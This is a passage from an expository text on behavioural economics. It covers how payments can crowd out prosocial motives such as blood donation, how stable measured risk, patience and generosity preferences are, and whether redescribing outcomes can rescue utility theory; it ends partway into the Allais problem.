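More recent survey evidence is less discouraging about payment. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024) used a randomised choice experiment to test combining local referendums with payments to residents. They concluded that this combination could overcome local opposition to a waste site. A payment that residents can vote on may look less like a bribe than one offered from outside. The Swiss result does not seem to apply to every offer of payment for accepting nuclear waste.

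### Payment for blood

The debate about crowding out began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared blood donation in the United Kingdom, where donors were unpaid, and the United States, where many were paid. He argued that payment would waste blood, raise the cost of each unit, and attract donors who had reason to hide their illnesses. He also thought unpaid giving was morally better. Economists often credit him with predicting that payment would reduce the number of donations, but according to *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013), he did not predict this.

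His critics disputed the claim that payment reduces supply. *A fair exchange*, an article about paying kidney donors, cites Gary Becker and Richard Posner's observation that the American system was collecting more blood per person at the time. This comparison is weak evidence either way, since the two countries differed in many ways besides payment.

Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2005) ran an experiment in Sweden that seemed to show that payment reduced the supply of blood donors. They asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Some were offered nothing, some about $7, and some the same sum with the option of giving it to a cancer-related charity.

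| Share willing to join | No payment | About $7 | About $7, with the option of giving it to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The payment greatly reduced the share of women who agreed, while the small rise among men could easily be due to chance. Letting women give the money away restored the original figure. It's difficult to explain this by saying that the payment made donating seem risky to women, because it should have seemed just as risky when they could give the money away.

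### How a payment hides a person's motives

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain such results with a model in which people care about what others think of them. A person who gives blood without pay shows that she cares about helping. If donors are paid, observers can't tell whether she wanted to help or wanted the money, so she gets less credit. If the lost credit matters more to her than the money, she may stop donating.

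In the model, a person chooses how much to contribute, a, and receives a payment of y for each unit. Her utility is

U = (v<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>y</sub>y)a − C(a) + μ<sub>a</sub>E(v<sub>a</sub> | a, y) − μ<sub>y</sub>E(v<sub>y</sub> | a, y).

Here v<sub>a</sub> is how much she values contributing for its own sake, v<sub>y</sub> is how much she values money, and C(a) is the cost of her effort. The two terms beginning with E are observers' estimates of her altruism and her greed, given what she contributed and what she was paid. She wants the first to be high and the second low, and μ<sub>a</sub> and μ<sub>y</sub> are how much she cares about each.

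Observers know that her contribution depends on v<sub>a</sub> + v<sub>y</sub>y, but they can't see the two parts separately. If nobody is paid, y = 0, and people contribute different amounts only because some are more altruistic. As y rises, differences in greed account for more of the variation. In the simplest case, where altruism and greed are unrelated, the share of the variation that comes from altruism is

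ρ(y) = σ<sub>a</sub>² / (σ<sub>a</sub>² + y²σ<sub>y</sub>²),

where σ<sub>a</sub>² and σ<sub>y</sub>² are the variances of altruism and greed across the population. This share also determines how much credit a person gets for contributing more.

Suppose the two variances are equal, the cost of contributing is a²/2, and people want to look altruistic but don't mind looking greedy, so μ<sub>y</sub> = 0. The average contribution is then the average v<sub>a</sub>, plus y times the average v<sub>y</sub>, plus μ<sub>a</sub>ρ(y). For illustration, let the average v<sub>a</sub> be 2, the average v<sub>y</sub> be 1 and μ<sub>a</sub> be 4.

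| Payment per unit | Contribution due to altruism and money | Contribution due to reputation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

Payments of 1, 2 or 3 lead to smaller contributions than no payment. When the payment reaches 4, people have lost nearly all of the reputational reason to contribute, but the money makes up for that loss. If people also mind looking greedy, even a tiny payment can reduce contributions.

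In this example, each person's utility function stays the same whatever the payment. People behave differently because the payment changes what observers can infer from their behaviour. Bénabou and Tirole's model therefore explains crowding out without assuming unstable preferences, provided that the utility function includes other people's opinions.

The observer can also be the person herself. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people remember what they did better than why they did it, so someone who wants to think of herself as generous may avoid being paid even when nobody else will know.

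The Swedish results fit the model if women care more than men about appearing compassionate. Women would then donate more without payment and react worse to being offered it, and giving the money to charity would make their motives clear again. But Bénabou and Tirole assumed that women care more about appearing compassionate and did not measure it. Niza and colleagues also note that Mellström and Johannesson found the difference in how men and women responded to payment only after looking at the data, and that larger studies have not reproduced it.

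A more direct test is to vary whether anyone is watching. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009) ran this experiment in *Doing Good or Doing Well?* and found that payments were more likely to be counterproductive when people did good deeds in public. This supports Bénabou and Tirole's explanation over the idea that money simply makes a task feel less worthwhile, which should happen in private too.

The model explains the day-care result less well. When there is a fine, a parent who arrives on time may just be saving 10 shekels, so punctuality is weaker evidence of consideration for the teacher. The fine could therefore have reduced the credit parents got for being on time. But removing the fine should then have restored that credit, and parents should have become punctual again. They did not, so a lasting change in beliefs or norms is still needed to explain the result.

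### Rewards at real blood drives

Larger experiments have since tested rewards for real blood donors. In *Blood Donations and Incentives*, Goette and Stutzer studied more than 10,000 previous donors in Switzerland and offered some of them lottery tickets or free cholesterol tests. The lottery tickets increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, but the cholesterol test had no clear effect. They found no drop in donations after the experiment ended.

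In *Rewarding Altruism?*, a field experiment with nearly 100,000 people, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that rewards made people more likely to donate, and that more valuable rewards had larger effects. Some of the extra donations came from people who would otherwise have given elsewhere or at another time, and donations fell briefly when the rewards ended. The rewards still increased donations after accounting for these shifts.

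Two reviews from 2013 summarise this research differently. Macis, who wrote one with Lacetera and Slonim, reports that 18 of the 19 rewards in the field studies they examined had a positive effect. Niza and colleagues found seven suitable randomised studies, could combine five of them, and concluded that incentives had no effect on whether people donated.

The reviews' results differ less than their conclusions do. Niza and colleagues' estimate implies that if 10% of people would donate without an incentive, about 12% would donate with one. Their 95% confidence interval, from about 9% to 15%, is consistent with a substantial increase but not with a large fall. Macis and his colleagues included more kinds of evidence, but they counted positive results, which doesn't show how large the effects were. They had also run some of the studies themselves.

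The rewards blood services have tried probably increase giving somewhat, and there is little evidence that they reduce donations. They were mostly small gifts, such as T-shirts and $5 gift cards, and donors often received them just for turning up. Macis suggests that donors saw them as tokens of appreciation rather than payment.

If so, the form of a reward matters as well as its value. Niza and colleagues describe a survey in which 467 donors in an Italian town said they would stop donating if given €10 in cash, but not if given a €10 voucher. A utility function that counts only the value of the reward can't explain this, because cash can buy anything the voucher can. Bénabou and Tirole's model can explain it if taking cash looks greedier than taking a voucher.

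However, people can be poor at predicting the effects of rewards and fines. Free cholesterol tests were among the most popular rewards in earlier surveys, yet they were the only reward in Macis's review that had no effect. Surveys had also suggested that rewards would discourage donors, but field experiments mostly found the opposite. In the day-care research, survey respondents predicted that a fine would work, but it failed in the field. The surveys were too pessimistic about rewards in general and too optimistic about the fine, so no simple correction would fix them.

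### How often incentives backfire

Reviews of crowding out can seem to contradict each other because researchers use the term for two different things. Economists usually look for a fall in the behaviour while the incentive is in place, and psychologists for a fall below the original level after the incentive has ended, when money no longer makes up for a weaker motive.

Bruno Frey and Reto Jegen surveyed laboratory and field studies and concluded that there was compelling evidence of crowding out, but that crowding out outweighed the ordinary effect of a price only "in specific cases". Bénabou and Tirole mention several such cases besides the day-care centres. Schoolchildren collecting for charity raised less money when they were paid according to how much they raised. In experiments on work contracts, people put in less effort when the contract specified fines for poor performance. Bénabou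 and Tirole also point to plenty of evidence that incentives work, for instance in ordinary jobs.

Trials of payments for healthier behaviour have found little lasting harm. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (2013) describes a review of 19 studies in which payments helped people stop smoking while the payments lasted. Afterwards, people who had been paid were no more likely to smoke than the others, and in the largest study they were still less likely to smoke 15 months later. Nine trials of payments for weight loss also found no difference at follow-up. However, these people were helping themselves, so they had less of a reputation for generosity to lose.

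Penalties also work well in some large field studies. In *Salience, Incentives, and Timely Compliance*, Dusek, Pardo and Traxler (2020) randomly varied the letters sent with 80,000 speeding tickets. Drivers were more likely to pay when the letter emphasised the penalties for paying late. Diplomats in New York left far fewer parking tickets unpaid once the city could take away their licence plates. Neither group was relying on a favour that a penalty could turn into a purchase, and the penalties gave them no reason to think the authorities were more lenient than they had assumed.

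An incentive can increase contributions and still weaken people's other motives. In the example from Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who are paid 4 contribute slightly more than they would unpaid, but their concern for reputation barely affects what they do any more. A blood service that only counted donations would notice the small increase but miss the crowding out. To detect the crowding out, researchers would have to measure the motive separately or compare the effect of the same payment in public and in private, as Ariely and colleagues did.

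## Whether the same person is consistent across tasks, situations and years

Most of the experiments described so far compared groups. In Haifa, for example, the weekly totals in the first study show that lateness doubled, but not which parents changed. An economist who measures a person's utility function in the laboratory usually wants to use it elsewhere, perhaps to predict how much that person will save or give to charity next year. This works only if the person keeps the same function. To find out whether people do, researchers have tested the same people repeatedly, with different tasks, and outside the laboratory.

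### Averages, rankings and individuals

Suppose three people each divide $10 with a stranger on three occasions.

| | Gift, anonymous | Gift, face to face | Gift, anonymous, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1 | $3 | $3 |
| Ben | $2 | $4 | $1 |
| Carla | $3 | $5 | $2 |
| Average | $2 | $4 | $2 |

When they meet the stranger, everyone gives $2 more. This doubles the average gift, but Carla still gives the most and Ana the least. A year later, the average anonymous gift is unchanged, but each of the three people has a different rank.

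Researchers usually use a correlation to measure whether people keep their places relative to one another. It is 1 if people's scores on two occasions line up perfectly and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. Here the correlation between the anonymous and face-to-face gifts is 1, and between the two anonymous gifts it is −0.5.

Everyone's utility function can change between two situations even when the shares they give in each have a correlation of 1. Suppose each person divides money with a stranger and has the utility function (1 − b)·ln(own) + b·ln(other), where b is the weight on the stranger's payoff. Each person then gives away the share b. If Ana's b is 0.1 when she is anonymous and 0.3 when she is face to face, and everyone else's b also rises by 0.2, the shares given in the two situations are perfectly correlated.

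People's choices can also change while their utility function stays the same. Suppose a woman's utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, and she can take either $50 for certain or an even chance of $120 or nothing. She will take the $50 if she already has less than $125, and the gamble if she has more. If she gets richer between two experiments, she may seem to have become bolder. Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, point out that if everyone gets richer at the same rate, the most cautious people should still be the most cautious afterwards, which is one reason to look at rankings.

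### How noise lowers a correlation

People misread questions, have good and bad days, and pick at random between options they like equally. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance in people's scores that does not come from such noise.

Suppose lasting differences between people have a variance of 1 and the noise also has a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, and the reliability is 0.5. Two measures like this of the same preference have only the lasting part in common, so their correlation is 1/2, even though the true correlation is 1. More generally,

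observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

To correct for noise, researchers divide the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The correction is risky when reliability is low. If both reliabilities were 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.3 would become 1.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

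Researchers often estimate reliability by giving people the same test twice, but this counts real changes in preferences as noise. Varying the time between tests helps separate the two. Noise should lower the correlation between the two sets of results as much after a month as after eight years, while gradual changes in preferences should lower it more over longer gaps.

### The same questions years later

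Chuang and Schechter reviewed studies that had measured the same people's preferences at least twice. The table shows some of them.

| Preference | People | Time between tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 109 American business students | 3 weeks | 0.55 |
| Risk | 666 Italian investors | 2 years | 0.13 |
| Risk | 124 American children and parents | 3 years | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| Patience | 961 people in Mali | 1 week | 0.61 to 0.67 |
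| Patience | 250 low-income Americans | 2 years | 0.40 |
| Generosity | 40 German students | 3 months | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| Contributing to a common pot | 196 people in Vietnam | 6 years | 0.12 to 0.28 |

Most of these correlations are positive, but nearly all are well below the 0.8 that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives as a benchmark for a reliable measure. The true correlations may be even lower, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish their results. Evidence on generosity is particularly limited. The Vietnamese study was the review's only study of social preferences with more than 100 people.

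*Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, by Meier and Sprenger, reports a two-year field study of about 1,400 low-income Americans. Average patience did not change over the two years, although some individuals' choices did.

Chuang and Schechter also followed villagers in rural Paraguay and found less consistency. The correlation between 2007 and 2009 was −0.06 for hypothetical choices about risk, among 49 people, and −0.11 for gifts in an anonymous dictator game, among 41. The samples are too small to rule out a modest positive correlation, but a strong one is very unlikely. The correlation was higher for patience, at 0.43, and highest for a survey question about how many people in the village they trusted, at 0.53.

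Many of the villagers seem to have misunderstood the risk questions. Even after a second explanation, 19% in 2007 and 27% in 2009 said they would rather have 50,000 guaraníes for certain than an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. If just as many people were confused but happened to choose the better option, around half of the participants in 2009 did not understand the question. However, leaving out those who made the obvious mistake did not raise the correlation. Illness, theft and changes in income also did not explain why people's choices had changed.

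Some villagers had learned from earlier rounds. In 2002, one man sent all his money to an anonymous partner, who could have returned some of it but gave nothing back. When the researchers visited again in 2007, he told one of them that he had learned his lesson. He may have been as generous as before but expected less of his neighbours.

The largest study of this kind covers only risk. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 579,114 respondents in 33 long-running surveys. They estimated a reliability of 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks and 0.60 for questions about how often they do risky things. Reliability was only 0.25 for decision tasks such as choosing between gambles, so about three-quarters of the variance in those scores was noise.

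Chuang and Schechter saw no clear sign that correlations between repeated measurements were lower after longer gaps. With far more data, Bagaïni and colleagues found that they were, especially for self-reports. This suggests that people's self-reported willingness to take risks changes over the years. For the tasks, the length of the gap mattered less, and noise was the bigger problem.

Risky habits had an average reliability of 0.60, but smoking had a reliability of 0.91 and unethical behaviour only 0.18. Smoking may be so stable because it is addictive, in which case its stability is weak evidence that smokers have a stable attitude to risk.

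### Many measures of risk in the same people

If each person has one attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should agree. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking in a single day. The measures included questionnaires, reports of habits such as drinking and gambling, and tasks such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to inflate a virtual balloon that might burst.

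Frey and colleagues found that how boldly people acted on one task barely predicted how boldly they acted on another. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.08, so ranking people from boldest to most cautious on each task produced rankings that matched little more than random ones would have. The average correlation between a task and a questionnaire about attitudes was 0.06. Between two questionnaires it was somewhat higher, at 0.20.

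Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for the questionnaires and 0.46 for the tasks. So people's results on a given task were moderately stable over time, even though their results on different tasks were nearly unrelated.

Frey and colleagues also calculated a general score for each person from what the measures had in common. Its retest correlation was 0.85, close to that of intelligence scores. This is the best evidence that people have a lasting attitude to risk. But the score mainly reflected the questionnaires and reported habits. It explained little or nothing of what people did in the tasks, which economists usually use to estimate utility functions.

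Noise explains only part of the disagreement. When Frey and colleagues corrected the correlations for unreliability, they rose substantially, but the gap between tasks and the other measures remained. In a rough calculation from their averages, dividing the correlation of 0.08 between tasks by the tasks' retest correlation of 0.46 gives about 0.17, and the same correction raises the correlation between tasks and questionnaires from 0.06 to about 0.11.

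The results for tasks differ in the surveys that Bagaïni and colleagues combined. The correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.20, but because the tasks had a reliability of 0.25, the true correlation could be as high as 0.8. The difference may come partly from the choice of tasks. The survey tasks mostly concerned money, such as investments, insurance or gambling, while Frey and colleagues also included one about traffic. Even in their data, results from several lottery tasks were related. So people may have a fairly consistent attitude to monetary gambles that a single task measures badly.

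In the combined surveys, the correlation between what people said about themselves and what they did in tasks was about 0.1 or less. Correcting for noise raises it to only about 0.26, so noise alone cannot explain the disagreement.

The questionnaires may measure more than a fixed self-image. Frey and colleagues cite research on impulsiveness in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. They suggest that a person answering a general question draws on many remembered occasions, so the peculiarities of each one matter less.

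Wölbert and Riedl (2013), in *Measuring time and risk preferences*, found that 53 Dutch students made quite stable choices about risk and patience over five to ten weeks. These choices matched the financial decisions the students reported but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas of life.

### From the laboratory to a charity collector

Economists often use gifts in the dictator game to measure how generous a person is. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's choices in several such games with their behaviour outside the laboratory, and found that the choices explained the behaviour poorly. In the earlier research they reviewed, the average correlation between the two was 0.14, which means that choices in a game account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour elsewhere.

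In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tried to find out what the games were missing. Their participants, mostly students, played a version of the dictator game and came back a few days later for unrelated tasks. The researchers then paid them €15 in small notes and coins. On their way out, the participants crossed a square where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to give to a charity. They did not know she was part of the study.

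| Game | People | Average gift in the game | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 102 | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| Give from €5 to a similar charity | 102 | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| Earn the €5 first, then give to the charity | 101 | €1.34 | about 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then meet a collector at the laboratory door | 98 | €1.21 | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate acts, so donations in the square were not mostly noise. The standard game predicted them poorly, at least partly because it was a different kind of situation. Prediction improved most when people had earned the money.

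Playing the games first does not seem to have changed what people gave later, since control groups who had not played them gave similar amounts in the square. A few weeks after the experiment, the participants received an email with links about volunteering for charities. Games that were more like the encounter in the square were no better at predicting who followed the links. The last game therefore seems to have measured how people respond to a charity collector rather than how generous they are in general.

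This helps to explain the low average in earlier research. Levitt and List argue that the moral cost of selfish behaviour depends on who is watching and which norms apply, so a person could have a stable concern for others and still act differently in the laboratory than outside it. But predicting donations from a laboratory gift would require knowing how those conditions differ between the two settings.

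### What people think the game is like

People given the same instructions in an experiment may still see the situation differently. Suppose two people both give a tenth of their money to beggars and share equally with friends. If the dictator game reminds one of them of a beggar and the other of a friend, they will give different amounts, although their preferences are the same.

In *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, Detemple (2024) asked 600 Americans which everyday situation the dictator game reminded them of. About a fifth thought of charity. Others thought of friends, of parents and children, or of bosses and employees, and 11% thought of something that involved no other person. Research assistants sorted the answers into categories, and two randomly chosen participants had an 84% chance of falling into different ones. With only two categories, social and non-social, the chance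 fell to 21%.

All participants had answered questions to check that they understood the rules, so confusion is an unlikely explanation. The answers also depended on what people had just done. Some had first played a trust game, in which one player sends money that the experimenter doubles, and the other decides how much to return. These people were more than twice as likely to think of charity during the dictator game.

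Participants who thought of a social situation gave an average of 39 points out of 100, compared with 31 for the rest. People who gave more in the game also reported more altruistic behaviour in their own lives, but only if the game reminded them of charity or of helping and sharing in general. There was no clear relationship among those who thought of friends or of parents and children.

These results are suggestive at best, because the groups were small and people reported their own altruism. Detemple also asked about the comparisons only after people had decided how much to give, so some may have chosen a comparison that justified their decision. Detemple suggests that changing perceptions could explain why people's choices in Paraguay were so unstable. If a villager thought of a needy neighbour in 2007 and of a lottery in 2009, the gift could change even if the villager's concern for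 neighbours did not. Testing this would require recording the same people's choices and perceptions at least twice.

### The stability a utility function needs

A fixed utility function requires each person's own weights, such as Ana's b in the invented example, to stay the same. A stable average or a stable ranking of people isn't enough. Nearly all of Andreoni and Miller's students made choices that satisfied GARP in one session, but we can't tell from one session whether the same function would fit a student's choices a year later or in front of a charity collector.

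The evidence for stable rankings is reasonably good when people describe themselves or face nearly the same situation again, but much weaker when the task changes. Correlations are also unaffected by any shift that is the same for everyone, so even the correlation of 0.65 in Wang and Navarro-Martinez's last experiment does not show that people gave the amounts a fixed function would predict.

The data contain signs that people did not give their own money and the charity's the same weights in both settings. Participants who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 to a similar charity in the second game, only a few days earlier. With €15 in their pockets, they were richer in the square than in the game, so a utility function with fixed weights would not normally predict that they would stop giving. The function would also have to include something else, such as whether they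 had earned the money or whether anyone expected them to give.

Much of the instability in risk tasks is noise, so low correlations do not prove that people lack stable preferences. A person could have a fixed attitude to monetary gambles and express it very unreliably. But that person's next choice is equally hard to predict whether or not the underlying preference is stable, and an average of many choices from similar situations would predict it better than a utility function estimated from one task.

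## Writing the context into the utility function

People who gave to charity in the laboratory but walked past the collector in the square may have had the same preferences in both places. Perhaps they cared about whether they had earned the money, and a utility function that left this out was bound to look unstable. Economists who believe in stable preferences can respond to most anomalies in this way. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

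1. People care about more than material outcomes. They also care about things like manners and fairness.
2. A description of an outcome should include everything about it that the person cares about.
3. Described in this way, the options in one context differ from those in another, even if the material outcomes are the same.
4. So someone who chooses differently in the two contexts has not changed their ranking. They have chosen from different options.

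The first premise is hard to dispute, because people have given up money in so many experiments. The second follows from what a utility function is meant to do. The argument can fail at the third, which may hold for some anomalies but not others.

### Stable tastes and changing costs

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took the belief in stable preferences further than most economists did. They proposed explaining all widespread or persistent behaviour without appealing to changes in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

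In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine what they buy with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. They get utility from that enjoyment, not directly from their purchases. When someone listens to more and more music, they think she is getting better at listening rather than acquiring a taste for it. Suppose a beginner needs an hour to produce one unit of enjoyment and chooses four units a week. With practice, she needs only half an hour per unit. If she then chooses 12 units because each takes less time, she will listen for six hours a week instead of four, with the same utility function as before.

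With heroin, by contrast, past use makes euphoria harder to produce. A user who once needed one dose per unit of euphoria and chose 10 units may later need two doses per unit and choose only 8 units. Her use rises from 10 doses to 16 while her euphoria falls. The theory also predicts that taxing a harmful addictive good will reduce addicts' use of it only slightly.

Stigler and Becker objected to explaining behavior by changes in taste because such explanations have "endless degrees of freedom," whereas economic theory limits how people can respond to prices and incomes. But a person's skill at enjoying music is difficult to observe, and an economist who infers it from how much that person listens is only renaming a change in taste.

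### The last apple

The argument works well for a dinner guest in Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). Like Erna, she politely declines the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two.

This violation of menu independence disappears if we treat "taking the last piece" and "taking a piece and leaving another" as different outcomes. A utility function that assigns −1 to the first, 1 to the second, and 0 to taking nothing fits both choices. We can also easily describe the difference between the two acts without looking at what she chose, and she would probably mention it herself if asked.

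But Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a person's choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. An observer who knew nothing about table manners could not tell whether this guest was polite or confused.

In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. With only tea on offer, she doesn't know whether people take cocaine at the house, and she learns from the longer menu that they do. If she prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine, her choice can change because her beliefs change, while her ranking stays the same.

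Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the guest's behaviour without adding new outcomes. In their model, she always ranks an apple above nothing, but a norm forbids her to take the last one, so she chooses the best option the norm allows. If bad manners only lowered her utility, she would take the last apple when she was hungry enough, but under an absolute prohibition she never would.

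*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) argues that neither approach shows very much by itself. Once the last apple counts as a different option from an apple with another beside it, the two menus no longer share the options that caused the trouble, so choices from them can't be inconsistent. An eccentric guest who took the last apple but declined one when there were two would also count as consistent. The new description allows the polite guest's choices, but it predicts them only if we also assume that she dislikes taking the last piece.

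### Two descriptions of the same deaths

A difference of this kind is much harder to find in the disease problem, where the same number of people survive whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. Stigler and Becker's approach doesn't help either, since the wording doesn't change prices or anyone's income or skills.

An economist could still list "200 people saved" and "400 people dead" as separate outcomes, but with 600 people at risk, neither can occur without the other. Taking an apple and taking the last apple are different, because a guest can do the first without doing the second. The two descriptions would also differ if people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", but experimenters have still found a strong effect after adding the word "exactly".

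The most plausible candidate is the distress people may feel at the thought of condemning 400 people to death. The sure option may bring that thought to mind only when the wording mentions deaths. However, the wording changes only what people are thinking about. Anyone who fully understood the problem would know that the sure option leaves 400 people dead under either wording.

Counting feelings as outcomes would rescue the third premise, but only if researchers could measure the feelings separately from the choices. If their only evidence for a feeling is that people switched to the gamble, they can't also use it to explain the switch.

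### A function that always fits

If an economist can count the wording as part of the outcome, there is no obvious limit to what else can count. At the extreme, the utility function could assign 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else. Everyone always maximises this function, even someone who chooses by tossing a coin. It is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down until the person has acted.

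*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives a subtler method. An investor called Herb wants only a high return, but he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. No utility function can represent this cycle. But we can split the Fiat shares into two outcomes, according to what else is on offer.

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
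| Fiat, when the alternative is Renault | 4 |
| Renault | 3 |
| Volkswagen | 2 |
| Fiat, when the alternative is Volkswagen | 1 |

Now the numbers fit all three of Herb's choices. The same method works on any cycle of this kind, so transitivity no longer rules anything out.

Decision theorists have worried about this for decades. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that after such a redescription, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how to interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty, both as a description of choices and as a standard for judging them.

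The essay *Altruism and morality* (2025) makes the same criticism of utility maximisation in general. It argues that no evidence could show that a person wasn't maximising utility, because nobody can observe utility. For example, someone who chooses $4 over $5 may enjoy losing, and a diner who orders steak one day and fish the next may have seen a television report about mad cow disease in between.

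Defenders of utility maximisation have partly conceded the point. The economist Herbert Gintis and Dirk Helbing wrote that the model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences". In their view, a utility function summarises what people want, and leaving out their motives is not a flaw. Gary Becker defended the theory by pointing to its predictions. The essay argues that these come from Becker's additional assumptions rather than from utility maximisation. That is probably right, but many useful theories need additional assumptions to make predictions. Newton's second law, for example, can't be used to predict a planet's path without a law of gravity.

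The essay goes too far in calling utility maximisation unfalsifiable. If researchers decide in advance what counts as an outcome, people's choices can refute the theory. The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment could have failed the GARP test, and a few did. The diner's choices can't refute it, but only because the economist can add mad cow disease to the outcomes after the diner has chosen.

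### Who decides which differences count?

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on redescription. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because turning down the mountains to stay home would be cowardly.

Maurice's preferences form a cycle, like Herb's, but he seems to have a good reason for them. Broome's principle is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is arguably such a difference, so "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" can be separate outcomes. Herb's Fiat shares bring the same return whatever the alternative, so they remain a single outcome and his preferences remain irrational. Under the same principle,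 the guest's two apples could also count as different outcomes, but 200 survivors and 400 deaths presumably could not.

But someone has to judge which differences make a preference rational. Filipović imagines that Maurice has another reason for choosing the mountains. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly watching it after refusing to visit them. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to count this as a separate outcome, Herb's strong dislike of buying a Fiat when he could buy a Volkswagen seems to be one too. According to Filipović, we have to decide whether Maurice is entitled to treat the two ways of staying at home as different before we can say whether feeling silly really makes staying at home worse. So we can't decide whether silliness counts by asking whether it makes staying at home worse.

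Broome was asking which preferences are rational. An economist who wants to predict what Herb will buy doesn't need his dislike to be reasonable, as long as he has it. If Herb reliably avoids Fiat whenever Volkswagen is available, the odd list of outcomes may predict his purchases quite well.

James Dreier therefore looked to the person's actual concerns. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes his suggestion that we ask Maurice whether he cares that the alternative to mountaineering is staying at home. If Maurice had just not noticed the cycle, his preferences are irrational after all. Dreier would also consider choices that Maurice can never face, such as one between mountaineering and the kind of staying at home that involves turning down Rome. Mamou objects that a person would have to work through very many of these impossible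 choices, and that the answers may still not show why the cycle arose.

Baccelli and Mongin also think actual preferences are the best guide, but point out that a theorist then has to establish that the person both distinguishes and ranks the outcomes as the theorist does. A person might do the first without the second, as when a guest knows exactly what good manners require and takes the last apple anyway.

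Asking people may not rule out differences in wording, either. In the experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people who had given different answers to the two versions of a framing problem thought this was somewhat reasonable. But people can think this without naming any difference between the outcomes.

Filipović's own solution is to stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity apply only to some kinds of choice. Economists would then have to say in advance where a single utility function should work and where it shouldn't.

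### Predicting choices in new contexts

Economists can also limit redescription by checking whether it helps them predict anything. Stigler and Becker wrote that economists should assume stable or changing tastes depending on which assumption gives more useful results. By this standard, an economist who adds context to a utility function should be able to use it to predict choices in contexts that were not used to build it. The function should also have few new adjustable parameters.

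Suppose an apple is worth 1 to Sen's guest, nothing is worth 0, and taking the last piece of anything lowers her utility by c. She declines the last apple if c is greater than 1. The same c predicts that she will decline the last pear if she likes pears no more than apples, and that she will take it if it becomes worth more to her than c. If she likes pears no more than apples but takes the last pear anyway, the function is wrong. An economist could save it by adding a separate penalty for pears, and later another for biscuits. But with ten free numbers for ten situations, the function can fit any choices she makes, so it only records what she did.

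*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) considers explaining a person's choices by several rankings when one is not enough. The guest needs two, one for when a single piece is left and one for when there are more. Two rankings that covered hundreds of dinners would be a good explanation, but a separate ranking for each dinner would explain nothing.

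Krupka and Weber's function nearly meets this standard because they measured norms separately and gave them a single weight. However, that weight did not carry over well to every game.

A redescription that sounds convincing can also fail once someone works out the details. Baccelli and Mongin show this with a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls determines the prize, in millions of francs.

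| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

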